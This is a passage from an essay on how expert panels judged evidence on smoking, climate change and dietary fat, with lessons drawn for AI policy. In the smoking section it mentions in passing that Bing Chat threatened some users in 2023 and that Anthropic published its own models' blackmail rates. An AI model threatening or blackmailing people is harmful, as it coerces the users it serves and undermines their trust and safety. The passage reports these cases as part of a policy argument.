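| Oesophagus | 2.38 | 3.4 | No |
| Bladder | 2.28 | 1.9 | No |

In practice, strength and coherence counted most. The committee discussed specificity and temporality only for lung cancer. Consistency counted for less than one might expect. Agreement among 14 of 17 studies was enough for cancer of the larynx in 1964, but agreement among 16 of 18 was not enough for cancer of the bladder when a later panel applied the same criteria in 1982. Stating the criteria let outsiders check the committee's reasoning, but the members still had to use judgement.

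Researchers have since linked all four cancers to smoking. Anyone who took the committee's "not established" to mean "safe" would have been wrong about two of them.

The committee also reviewed two studies by the American Tobacco Company that had found no extra deaths among its workers. It rejected both for "major defects". The studies compared people healthy enough to hold a job with a general population that included the sick, and they didn't record which workers smoked. The committee didn't cite the studies' funding as a reason to reject them.

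### Why the conclusion lasted

Terry released the report on 11 January 1964, a Saturday, partly to limit its effect on the stock market. The committee unanimously concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. It put the average smoker's risk at nine to ten times a non-smoker's, and a heavy smoker's at twenty times or more.

The companies had attacked earlier reports at once, but this time they said almost nothing for several weeks. LeMaistre and colleagues credit the thorough review, the stated criteria and the decision to print the evidence, which fills about 90% of the report. They are judging their own work, but critics did have less to attack than usual. The companies could hardly call the members biased after declining to reject any of them. They also had tactical reasons to keep quiet. Later that month the president of Philip Morris, George Weissman, privately suggested giving smokers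 "a psychological crutch and self-rationale to continue smoking".

The tobacco industry had a say in selecting Terry's committee but had no seat on it. In the 1990s, Canada included three industry scientists on a ten-member committee on cigarette design. According to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*, the Canadian panels printed pro-industry minority opinions directly beneath the majority's conclusions. Terry's committee, by contrast, had agreed beforehand that all ten members would have to approve the final text.

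Opinion shifted quickly among both doctors and the public. In 1960 about a third of American doctors said smoking was definitely a cause of lung cancer, and nearly another third said it probably was. By 1965 more than 90% linked smoking to lung cancer. The share of the public who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968. In a survey published in 1965 and cited by the CDC (2024), 80% of non-smokers thought the report's claims were proven, compared with 52% of heavy smokers.

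A single report can't account for the whole change, since the evidence was growing anyway. The conclusion lasted mainly because it was true and later studies kept confirming it. The committee's procedure helps explain why most doctors accepted it so soon.

### "Doubt is our product"

The committee's one well-known mistake was calling smoking a habit rather than an addiction. One member, an expert on habit-forming drugs, had insisted on the definition the World Health Organization used at the time. Six months before the committee's report, Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo, which the committee never saw, that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug.

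Yeaman also listed lung cancer and emphysema among the "unattractive side effects" of cigarettes, but he introduced the list as what he assumed the committee would say. Without that introduction, the list sounds like a confession. He gave his own view more clearly in another line, where he hoped to prove that smoke contained no cause of disease but thought "the odds are greatly against success". PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* wrongly describes the document as a summary of the coming report. Yeaman wrote it in July 1963, and the committee didn't agree on lung cancer until October.

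In public the industry asked for more research. Manufacturers had set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954 and paid scientists willing to cast doubt on the evidence, according to *Blowing Smoke*, an exhibition by the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society at the University of Alabama. Lawyers helped choose some of the projects, and a lawyer preparing for lawsuits has different reasons for funding a study than a scientist who wants to know the answer. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) documents the lawyers' role from leaked papers.

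Two later documents describe the strategy openly. Someone at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product", in a paper transcribed in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*. In 1972, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, told its president that for nearly 20 years the industry had been "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Panzer's memo, which SourceWatch also quotes, lists support for objective research as part of the plan.

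The strategy kept the question open after the evidence had answered it, which is the reverse of premature closure. It didn't require anyone to lie about a particular study, because there is always more to learn about a disease. Six leading researchers had replied in 1959 that a rule against assessing the evidence until the last piece is in "would be a novel one for science".

Opponents of tobacco rules have also relied on weak sources in more recent disputes. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration asked for comments on regulating e-cigarettes, including possible limits on flavours. *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (2017) found that commenters who opposed regulation leaned more heavily than its supporters on work that had not passed peer review and whose authors had conflicts of interest. Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore (2014), in *‘It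 will harm business and increase illicit trade’*, examined 74 pieces of evidence that tobacco companies had cited against plain packaging in Britain and found no independent, peer-reviewed work supporting the companies' case. A lack of peer review is a less useful warning sign in AI, where commenters of all types often cite preprints.

### A confidence interval in court

In July 1962 Anne McClure of Durham, North Carolina, wrote to Terry asking the committee to consider non-smokers who had to breathe other people's smoke. The committee found too little evidence to reach a conclusion. By 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency had 30 studies of non-smokers married to smokers, and 24 of them had found a raised risk of lung cancer. That December the agency concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer that kills about 3,000 American non-smokers a year.

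From the 11 American studies, the agency estimated that living with a smoker multiplied the risk by 1.19, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.04 to 1.35. If the interval had included 1, the studies could not have ruled out the possibility that there was no effect. Researchers normally use a 95% interval, which is wider and so more likely to include 1. The agency had used a 95% interval in a 1990 draft.

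The agency switched to a 90% interval because smoking was already known to cause lung cancer, so second-hand smoke might plausibly raise the risk but not lower it. The agency therefore needed to guard against error in only one direction, and a 90% interval leaves the usual 5% chance of error on that side. The argument is respectable, but the agency adopted it partway through the assessment, which made it easy for the industry to say that officials had lowered the standard of evidence to get the answer they wanted.

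The change barely helped the agency's case, because a 95% interval recalculated from the published figures runs from about 1.01 to 1.38, which still narrowly excludes 1.

Tobacco growers and manufacturers sued, and in 1998 a federal judge in North Carolina, William Osteen, struck down the chapters on lung cancer. He found that the agency had committed itself to a conclusion before doing the research, had adjusted its methods to fit, and had failed to consult industry representatives as Congress required. An appeals court threw out his ruling in 2002 without deciding whether he was right about the science. It held that the assessment imposed no legal duties and so wasn't a decision that a court could review.

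For four years, then, opponents of smoking bans could cite a federal judgment against the assessment. Yet the assessment's conclusion was sound. In 2006 the Surgeon General put the added risk from living with a smoker at 20 to 30%, close to the agency's 19%. Terry had given the industry a hearing and left it with little to complain about. The agency needed to take more care because it had a weaker effect to prove, but it gave the industry grounds to challenge its procedure.

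### "Evidence-based" as a reason to wait

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell draw on this history in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that governments that demand strong evidence before regulating AI at all may never get that evidence. As examples of such demands, they quote Governor Newsom's veto message and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress found "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties. They also print a passage from that letter beside one from a doctor's 1965 testimony urging caution about tobacco rules, and invite readers to guess which is which.

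Although the passages sound alike, whether a speaker is stalling depends on what evidence they are ignoring. In 1965 the doctor had the committee's 7,000 articles to consider. In 2024 the only controlled trials of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks were small and had found no significant effect, so the members of Congress described the evidence fairly accurately.

Casper and his co-authors are more persuasive when they separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to document risks or report incidents. Weak evidence is a reason to adopt these sooner because they produce information. Casper and his co-authors list 15 such measures and treat the burden as small. That is fair for registering large models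 but less so for independent audits, especially at companies that haven't already promised to arrange them.

One of their targets is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 paper in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and his co-authors called its proposals too vague and objected that five of the 17 had not disclosed ties to companies. When many of the same researchers restated their case in 2025, they listed such ties and acknowledged that tobacco and oil companies had used talk of evidence to justify inaction. They also asked governments to make developers disclose more about their safety practices and to protect outsiders who test models. The two groups therefore agree on much of what governments should do now but disagree mostly about how much proof stricter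 rules would need.

The comparison with tobacco is most useful for understanding control of information. If a law had made Brown & Williamson hand over its research, the committee might well have reached the right conclusion about addiction. AI developers also know things that outsiders can't check. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report explaining why.

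But AI companies don't all behave like tobacco companies. Anthropic published its own models' blackmail rates, whereas Yeaman's memo became public only because someone leaked it. Hiscott (2025) points out in *Smokescreen* that some heads of AI companies emphasise the dangers of their technology, perhaps because worried regulators will turn to them for guidance. Officials who expect only denial, as with tobacco, may not notice when a company exaggerates the dangers.

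The comparison is weakest on the evidence of harm. Americans smoked 54 cigarettes per adult in 1900 and 4,345 in 1963, and lung cancer deaths rose in the decades after smoking became common. The committee's seven long-running studies had recorded 1,833 such deaths. Some harms from AI, such as fraud with cloned voices, can be counted in a similar way. But there is no comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics, and, as Transformer argues, ideally there never will be. Insisting on the kind of evidence the committee had would mean waiting for the disaster. Still, the tobacco companies' dishonesty about a harm that researchers had already measured is no evidence that an unmeasured danger is real.

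Transformer recommends "if-then" commitments, in which a developer or government decides in advance which safeguards must follow if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. Terry had also separated the facts from the response, but he left the response for later. The committee called for "appropriate remedial action" without naming any, and in 1965 Congress settled for a health warning on cigarette packets, weaker than the rule the Federal Trade Commission had wanted. Agreeing on the response first would have left less room for that kind of bargaining. Someone would still have to judge whether a model had the dangerous ability, which remains hard for biological weapons.

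## Climate: assessment panels, one famous graph and a five-author report

Luther Terry's committee on smoking worked for little more than a year and then disbanded. But governments needed repeated advice about the climate, so in 1988 two United Nations bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which later became a partial model for the International AI Safety Report. The IPCC has since had to defend a famous graph and admit to a well-known error. In 2025 the US energy department avoided the IPCC's slow procedures by asking five scientists to write their own assessment.

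### How the IPCC writes an assessment

The IPCC reviews published research and does none of its own. For each assessment, more than a thousand unpaid scientists work in three groups, which cover the physical climate, the effects of warming and ways to limit it. Member governments approve an outline, and both they and outside organisations with observer status nominate authors. The scientists who lead each group then choose among the nominees. Under the IPCC's (2013) procedures, they should aim for a range of scientific views and regions, and a mix of newcomers and veterans.

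Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. The authors revise it, and experts and governments review the second draft. Each chapter's two to four review editors, who can't be its authors, check that the authors deal with the comments. After accepting the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. Reviewers sent about 90,000 comments on the 2007 assessment, according to *Climate change assessments* (2010), an outside review by the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies.

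Most politicians read only the Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates must agree on its wording line by line, but the authors can refuse changes that contradict the chapters, which delegates accept as a whole. Disputing the summary later is awkward for a government whose own delegates approved it. But approval sessions commonly end with an all-night meeting, and the InterAcademy Council noted that the people with the most stamina and the countries with the largest delegations can have the most influence.

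IPCC authors describe uncertainty in words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "virtually certain" above 99%. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. In 2007 "high confidence" also meant about eight chances in ten of being right, but the IPCC has since told authors not to treat confidence as a probability.

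These definitions matter when someone quotes the summary. Suppose the authors call 30 statements "likely" and give each a probability of 67%. If those probabilities are accurate, about ten of the 30 will be false. A minister who repeats all 30 without the word "likely" will present those ten as facts.

A confidence scale also can't fix a vague statement. The InterAcademy Council found that some authors in 2007 had assigned "high confidence" to statements too vague to refute. It recommended giving numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes supported by enough evidence.

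### The hockey stick

Thermometer records cover most of the world only from the middle of the nineteenth century. Scientists estimate earlier temperatures from proxies, natural records such as tree rings, corals and ice cores. In 1998 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes combined many proxies into one estimate of Northern Hemisphere temperatures over six centuries, and in 1999 they extended it to 1,000 years. Their graph declines gently for 900 years and then rises steeply, like a hockey stick lying on its side.

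The second paper's title ended with the words "Inferences, Uncertainties, and Limitations". Its best-known conclusion was that the 1990s were "likely" the warmest decade in at least a millennium and 1998 the warmest year. The IPCC featured the graph prominently in its 2001 assessment, and Mann co-wrote the chapter that discussed it. *Hockey Stick Hokum*, a 2006 editorial in The Wall Street Journal, fairly complained that people often recited the claim "without qualification". Like METR's graph of task lengths, the graph had reached more people than its error margins had.

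Two Canadians, Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, criticized the statistics. Mann's team had used principal component analysis, which reduces many series of measurements to a few patterns that account for most of the variation. The analyst should first subtract each series' average over the whole period, but Mann's team subtracted the average for the twentieth century, when temperatures were rising.

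For example, a tree-ring series that stays at 0 for 900 years and at 1 for the last 100 has an overall average of 0.1 and a mean squared distance from that average of 0.09. The last century's average is 1, and the series' mean squared distance from that is 0.9, ten times as large. A series that fluctuates around the same level throughout has about the same mean squared distance from either average. The method therefore gave extra weight to series that already had the shape of a hockey stick.

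### Two reviews of one graph

In 2005 two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Joe Barton and Ed Whitfield, wrote to Mann and his co-authors demanding their data, computer code and funding records. The chairmen got a review from three statisticians led by Edward Wegman. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, requested another from the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies.

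In *Ad Hoc Committee Report on the 'Hockey Stick' Global Climate Reconstruction*, Wegman, Scott and Said upheld the criticism of the averaging and concluded that Mann's analysis could not support the claims about the 1990s and 1998. They could not reproduce his work because he had not fully documented his data and code. They argued that climate researchers should work more with statisticians, and that people who wrote the original papers should not also write the assessment.

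The National Research Council appointed 12 scientists, including John Christy, whose satellite studies opponents of climate policy had often cited. In their report, *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006), they expressed high confidence that the last few decades of the twentieth century were warmer than any comparable period in 400 years. They found it "plausible" that those decades were the warmest in 1,000 years, and had even less confidence in the claims about the 1990s and 1998. They also pointed out that such reconstructions are not the main evidence that people are warming the planet.

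The National Academies' press office kept the qualification in the headline of *'High Confidence' That Planet Is Warmest in 400 Years* (2006), which goes on to say that there is less confidence in reconstructions of temperatures before 1600.

The two reviews conflict less than their admirers suggest. In the transcript of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Questions Surrounding the 'Hockey Stick' Temperature Studies* (2006), Gerald North, who chaired the National Research Council's panel, agreed with Wegman about the averaging. But he told the committee that the criticisms "don't mean that the MBH claims were wrong" (MBH are the three authors' initials), only that the original papers were not convincing by themselves. Thomas Crowley had simply averaged the proxies and got essentially the same answer. Wegman replied that averaging could also produce the shape if a researcher chose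 suitable proxies, though he had not studied Crowley's paper closely enough to say that Crowley had done so.

Wegman's team examined whether Mann's papers proved their conclusion, while North's examined whether the conclusion was true given all the evidence. An advocate who quoted Wegman to suggest that the warming was an illusion would be citing selectively, as would one who quoted the word "plausible" from North's report to suggest that the papers had been sound.

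People can exaggerate a study's influence, as Whitfield did at the hearing. He said that arguments for the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding limits on greenhouse gases, "were primarily based on this new chart". Bart Stupak, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, reminded him that governments had agreed to the treaty in 1997, before either paper appeared. Another Democrat, Henry Waxman, asked North whether the consensus on human-caused warming would survive if the Mann studies had never existed. North thought it would. When Waxman asked about reducing emissions, North said that what to do was "somebody else's business", which is how Pielke's science arbiter would answer.

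Mashey (2010), in *Strange Scholarship in the Wegman Report*, alleged that Wegman's review was not independent because one of Barton's staff had supplied much of its source material. If true, this would matter for how the review's targets were chosen, but it wouldn't make the averaging correct, and North had accepted the criticism of the averaging.

Later research supported the graph's main conclusion. *Proxy-based reconstructions of hemispheric and global surface temperature variations* (Mann and others, 2008) followed the National Research Council's suggestions and used far more proxies. In 2021 the IPCC, drawing on work by many teams, expressed high confidence that the surface had warmed faster since 1970 than in any other 50-year period in at least 2,000 years. The 2001 assessment was mostly right about the warming, but it had relied too heavily on a new method that few people could check.

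The IPCC had no safeguard against scientists judging their own papers. Wegman's proposal to exclude them would remove many of the people who know the field best, as Terry's rule did for smoking. Letting them serve but having someone else assess their papers would avoid that loss. Access to the code would have helped as much, since critics could then have tested the averaging before the graph became famous.

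### Glaciers and the year 2035

In its 2007 report on the effects of warming, the IPCC stated that the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "and perhaps sooner" was very high if warming continued at the current rate. This was badly wrong, because glaciers that large can't melt so quickly. In the report's next sentence, the IPCC forecast instead that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

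The only source was a 2005 report by WWF, an environmental campaign group. Science 2.0's *InterAcademy Council Report Urges Fundamental Reform of IPCC* traces the date to speculation in a magazine in 1999. In a letter to *Science* in January 2010, the glaciologist J. Graham Cogley and three colleagues pointed to a 1996 report that gave the same two areas but the year 2350, and referred to glaciers worldwide outside the polar regions. If someone miscopied 2350 as 2035 and applied the forecast to the Himalaya, that would explain both sentences. The IPCC had endorsed a date whose chain of citations did not lead to any study of Himalayan glaciers that supported it.

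Reviewers had several chances to stop the claim. Six experts read the passage in the first draft, and none criticised it. On the second draft, David Saltz pointed out that the two sentences contradicted each other. The authors noted, "Missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler doubted that the claim held for the western Himalaya and named papers showing that some glaciers there were growing. The authors replied that they had been "unable to get hold of the suggested references". An IPCC staff member noticed that the section had only one reference.

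When India's government saw the draft summary, it called the claim "a very drastic conclusion" and asked the authors to add a source or delete it. The authors removed the boxes from the summary and reworded the statements, but left the date in the chapter. Line-by-line approval therefore gave some protection to the summary, which governments examined closely, but did not protect the longer text.

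The authors already had rules that should have prevented the error. They were supposed to assess unreviewed sources critically and label them in the reference list, but the InterAcademy Council found few such labels in the 2007 reports. They lacked someone with the time and authority to enforce the rules. The chapter on Asia alone drew 1,553 comments, and an author working through that many under a deadline can easily miss the two that matter.

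The outside reviewers asked the IPCC to specify which kinds of unreviewed source were unacceptable and to label the rest. They did not recommend a ban on all such sources, which would have excluded valuable material, including data from the International Energy Agency. In the previous assessment, journal articles had made up 84% of the references on physical science, but only 59% on effects and 36% on limiting warming. The reviewers also wanted review editors to summarise the most important objections to each chapter, so that authors would have to answer those in detail.

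The IPCC (2011) revised its procedures at a meeting in Kampala and now has a formal protocol for investigating possible errors. But the leaders of each working group, who are responsible for producing the report, still choose the review editors. The InterAcademy Council had warned that review could not be truly independent under that arrangement.

The IPCC had kept every comment and reply, so outsiders could find out what had gone wrong, identify the reviewers who had noticed the problem and read the authors' excuses. The error affected one passage in a very long report. A Dutch government agency that checked the regional chapters concluded that the assessment's main findings still stood.

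### What agreement can leave out

Other critics think a body that needs agreement will avoid alarming conclusions. In 2007 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. Its figures left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the authors found no adequate basis in the published research for estimating it. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *Science* that year that the IPCC, in seeking consensus, had given too little attention to such extreme possibilities.

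The IPCC can reply that it disclosed the gap. In the same summary, it warned that larger rises were possible and gave no upper limit. It also instructs its authors to identify competing views that have significant scientific support. This fairly answers a charge of concealment, but an engineer designing a sea wall would probably remember the 59 centimetres and forget the warning. In 2021 the IPCC stated alongside its main range that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It labelled this "low confidence", so readers could see both the extreme possibility and the weakness of the evidence for it.

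Governments can also influence what the IPCC leaves out. According to *Governmental Approval*, some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", partly because oil-producing countries wanted to divert attention from the main causes of warming. They can slow the panel's work too. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that governments had again failed to agree on a timetable for the next assessment, because some wanted it ready for treaty talks in 2028 and others wanted more time to review it.

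The pressure doesn't always favour caution. The same Dutch agency found that the 2007 summary on the effects of warming emphasised harm more than the chapters did. Christy complained to the InterAcademy Council that lead authors sometimes failed to cite views they disagreed with. The council's remedy was to make authors record that they had considered such views, even if they rejected them. That would help with both complaints, because readers could see the rejected arguments and judge them for themselves.

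### Five authors and a repeal

In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars and power plants. In March 2025 the agency's new head, Lee Zeldin, announced that he would reconsider it.

That spring the energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked five scientists to write a report on the subject. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026) notes that he picked them shortly after the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next national climate assessment. Two of the five, McKitrick and Christy, had taken part in the hockey stick dispute, McKitrick by attacking Mann's statistics and Christy by serving on North's panel. The others were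 Judith Curry, Steven Koonin and Roy Spencer.

The five argued that warming would probably do less damage than most scientists believed, and that American policies would have too small an effect on the global climate to detect. The energy department published their report in July 2025, on the same day the EPA proposed to repeal the finding and cited the report in support. Outside scientists could comment on the report only after the EPA had cited it. Since Zeldin had announced his review months earlier, the EPA's use of the report looks like what Weiss calls political use.

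All five members of Wright's group had relevant qualifications, and dissenters can find real mistakes, as McIntyre and McKitrick had. Wright's mistake was to appoint only dissenters. Christy had to reach a joint conclusion with 11 colleagues on North's panel who held other views, but Wright's group had no one to defend the mainstream position before publication.

The National Academies began a review on their own initiative. In September 2025 their committee concluded that the EPA's 2009 finding had been accurate and that later evidence had strengthened it. The committee called the evidence of current and future harm "beyond scientific dispute". That is unusually strong language for such a body, but it concerns whether greenhouse gases do harm, which is much better established than how much harm they will do in a particular place.

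### The law on advisory committees

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires committees that advise federal agencies to have balanced membership and hold public meetings. The group had met at least 18 times in secret, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*.

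The government claimed an exception for meetings at which people merely exchange facts or information with officials. Judge William Young rejected that argument on 17 September 2025. *Mass. Federal Judge Rules 'Secret' Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that he still refused an immediate injunction because he did not think the plaintiffs had suffered irreparable injury. The energy department had already disbanded the group. The government later stopped contesting the violation, and Young ordered it to hand over the group's records.

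On 30 January 2026 Young ruled in a final judgment that the group had been subject to the act. Lisa Friedman reported in The New York Times that the energy department had not denied failing to hold open meetings or assemble a balance of views. The remedy was limited. According to the Climate Litigation Database, Young declared that the government had repaired the injury by releasing the records, and he dismissed the EPA from the case because he found no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the energy department had broken the act.

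Two weeks later the EPA repealed the endangerment finding. States, cities and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), written by a supporter of the repeal, quotes their July 2026 motion, in which they accuse the agency of switching its evidence. They say the EPA used the five-author report in its proposal to argue that limits on vehicle emissions would be futile, then disclaimed the report in the final rule and substituted a new analysis based on data and methods it had not disclosed. If they are right, the agency based its decision on different evidence from what the public had commented on.

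By mid-August, the court had still not set a schedule for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a website sceptical of mainstream climate science. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* treated the repeal as in force and estimated that the extra air pollution from ending the standards for cars and power plants would add about $780 billion to the benefits already lost.

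The law rightly required balance and openness, but a court could enforce these requirements only after the report had appeared. Young's final ruling came six months after publication, when the public comment period on the repeal had closed. An agency can therefore appoint a one-sided committee, use its work in a proposal and release the records after losing in court. If agencies could not cite an advisory report until its authors had met the act's requirements, they would have a reason to comply from the start.

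## Nutrition: dietary fat, salt and the grading of evidence

The dispute over the hockey stick graph left the main conclusion about global warming intact, but nutrition researchers have argued for half a century about their field's main conclusions, including whether eating less fat prevents heart disease. They can't easily settle the question about fat by experiment, because heart disease takes decades to develop and few people will keep to an assigned diet for that long.

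### "Why not?"

In January 1977 Senator George McGovern, who chaired the Senate Select Committee on Nutrition and Human Needs, presented *Dietary Goals for the United States*, which the committee's staff had written with four outside consultants. The staff advised Americans to cut fat from about 40% of their calories to 30%, and saturated fat, found mostly in meat and dairy products, to 10%. They also set limits for cholesterol, sugar and salt. McGovern hoped the document would do for diet what the Surgeon General's report had done for smoking. But for that report Surgeon General Luther Terry had relied on ten scientists, rather than staff, to judge the evidence, and they did so by stated criteria.

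One of the consultants, the Harvard nutritionist Mark Hegsted, expected people to object that nobody had proved the diet would work. He told reporters that the question was "not why should we change our diet but why not?" He could identify no risk in eating less meat, fat, sugar and salt, and he expected important benefits. When evidence is weak, this is a reasonable way to decide, provided the change is harmless. People who cut fat usually eat more of something else, and Hegsted assumed they would choose fruit, vegetables and whole grains.

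By December the staff had prepared a second edition. In it, three committee members, Charles Percy, Richard Schweiker and Edward Zorinsky, wrote that the record showed "extreme diversity of scientific opinion". They quoted one professor of medicine who thought dietary changes could probably prevent thousands of early deaths a year, and another who called such advice "premature, hence unwise". The American Medical Association had told the committee that the evidence was not conclusive and that the goals might do harm. In October, Canada's health department had reversed its advice on cholesterol.

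The three senators expected most people to read only the two pages that listed the goals and the foods to choose, so they wanted a statement there, in bold print, that the value of changing one's diet remained controversial. They evidently didn't get their way, since they made this request in the foreword to the finished document. The committee had also published 869 pages of other people's views as a separate volume. The disagreement was therefore public, but few readers would have come across it.

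The staff raised the salt limit from 3 to 5 grams a day and removed the words "eat less meat", a deletion that pleased Senator Robert Dole of Kansas. They kept both limits on fat. In 1980 the US government repeated the advice to eat less fat in its first *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, and in 1983 a British committee recommended the same two limits.

Americans followed the advice only in that they got a smaller share of their calories from fat. According to *The Origins of the Obesity Epidemic in the USA*, that share fell from 36.7% in the late 1970s to 32.3% around 2000 for men, and fell similarly for women. But people also ate more in total, so the amount of fat they ate seems to have risen slightly. This shows that Hegsted's assumption about what people would eat instead was too hopeful, but it doesn't show that the guidelines caused obesity.

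### Six trials and 2,467 men

In *Evidence from randomised controlled trials did not support the introduction of dietary fat guidelines*, Harcombe, Baker and colleagues (2015) reviewed the experimental evidence that officials could have used. They found six randomised trials published before 1983 that met their criteria, with 2,467 participants, all men. Five of the trials had recruited only men who already had heart disease. Neither the American nor the British committee had cited any of the six.

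Harcombe and colleagues pooled the results in a meta-analysis. Of the 1,227 men who changed their diet, 370 died, as did 370 of the 1,240 who did not. Heart disease killed 207 men in the diet groups and 216 in the comparison groups. The risk ratio, the death rate in the diet groups divided by the rate in the comparison groups, was 0.996 for all deaths (95% confidence interval 0.865 to 1.147) and 0.989 for heart disease deaths (0.784 to 1.247).

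These results are compatible with anything from a 22% fall in deaths from heart disease to a 25% rise. A fall of 10% would save a great many lives in a country the size of the United States, and the six trials could easily have missed it. Most of the trials replaced animal fat with vegetable oil, and five of the six tested neither the 30% nor the 10% limit. The exception was a trial in Sydney with a target of 10% saturated fat, in which 39 of 221 men died on the diet and 28 of 237 died without it. Harcombe and colleagues therefore slightly overstated their case when they wrote in their abstract that the recommendations were "untested in any trial".

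Researchers concluded that the guidelines on dietary fat "should not have been introduced", as quoted in FoodNavigator's *Study claims fat guidelines 'should not have been introduced'*. Truswell, who had sat on the British medical committee that recommended less saturated fat in 1976, replied in *Fat facts* (2015), pointing out that the committees had other kinds of evidence. Scientists had known since 1957 that saturated fat raises cholesterol, and studies that followed people for ten years had found more heart disease among those with high cholesterol.

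Truswell also noted that in each country, deaths from heart disease began to fall about seven years after expert committees first gave the advice. That is weak support, because smoking and medical treatment were changing too. Kevin McConway, a statistician quoted by FoodNavigator, gave a better answer. He said that a study limited to trials shows little about the whole body of evidence in 1977, and that what matters now is whether today's evidence supports the advice.

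Researchers still disagree about whether replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat prevents heart disease, partly because they disagree about which old trials to trust. Truswell cited meta-analyses that found fewer heart attacks and similar events when people made this change. *The effect of replacing saturated fat with mostly n-6 polyunsaturated fat* (2017) attributes that benefit to badly controlled trials and finds no benefit when they are excluded. Among the six early trials, one of American veterans had the lowest risk ratio for deaths from heart disease, but 17% of its comparison group were heavy smokers, against 11% of the diet group.

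Harcombe and colleagues established that officials set numerical limits on dietary fat without support from trials. Officials could have acknowledged this and still given the advice. A reader who takes the paper as proof that saturated fat is harmless would be treating a null result from a small number of mostly sick men as settled evidence.

### The sugar industry's review

In 2016 Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz reported that they had found letters showing that the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group, paid Harvard nutritionists, including Hegsted, about $6,500 for an influential review of diet and heart disease. The review appeared in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967. The foundation set the review's objective, supplied papers to discuss and saw drafts, but the nutritionists did not disclose the foundation's role.

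*In defense of sugar*, a study of the sugar industry's public relations, describes the 1967 review as stressing the uncertainty of the evidence against sugar while overstating the certainty of the evidence against saturated fat. If so, the reviewers held the evidence against sugar, which their sponsor sold, to a stricter standard than the evidence against saturated fat.

The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer replied in *Science* in 2018 that Kearns and her co-authors had made ordinary conduct look like a conspiracy. Companies often paid for nutrition research in the 1960s, journals didn't require authors to disclose it, and many scientists had their own reasons to suspect fat. Kearns and her co-authors had acknowledged that their evidence that the industry shaped the review's conclusions was circumstantial. In 1977 Hegsted publicly backed a report that told Americans to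 eat about 40% less sugar, which also counts against the idea that the industry had bought his lasting loyalty.

The claim became broader as others repeated it. *Diabetic Neuropathy of the Retina and Inflammation*, an article about eye disease, cites Kearns and her co-authors as suggesting that the sugar industry may have largely influenced nearly five decades of nutrition research. One sponsored review can't support a claim that broad. *The Impact of Free Sugar on Human Health* at least mentions that some people dispute the account.

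### Two groups of researchers on salt

Eating less salt lowers blood pressure, which should prevent heart attacks and strokes, and the World Health Organization recommends less than 5 grams a day. Some researchers think very low intakes carry their own risks. In an earlier study of how researchers cite each other about salt, *Why do we think we know what we know?*, Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016) collected 269 reports on whether reducing salt across a population prevents heart disease, strokes or deaths. They classified 54% as supportive, 33% as contradictory and 13% as inconclusive.

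The balance depended on the type of report:

| Type of report | Supportive | Contradictory | Inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original studies | 27 | 34 | 7 |
| Systematic reviews | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Guidelines | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Comments, letters and other reviews | 106 | 51 | 19 |

Trinquart and colleagues found that half of the reports on original studies contradicted the case for less salt, but none of the guideline reports did. This doesn't prove that the guidelines were wrong, because the count didn't take the quality of the reports into account. A good guideline committee would give a strong study more weight than several poor ones.

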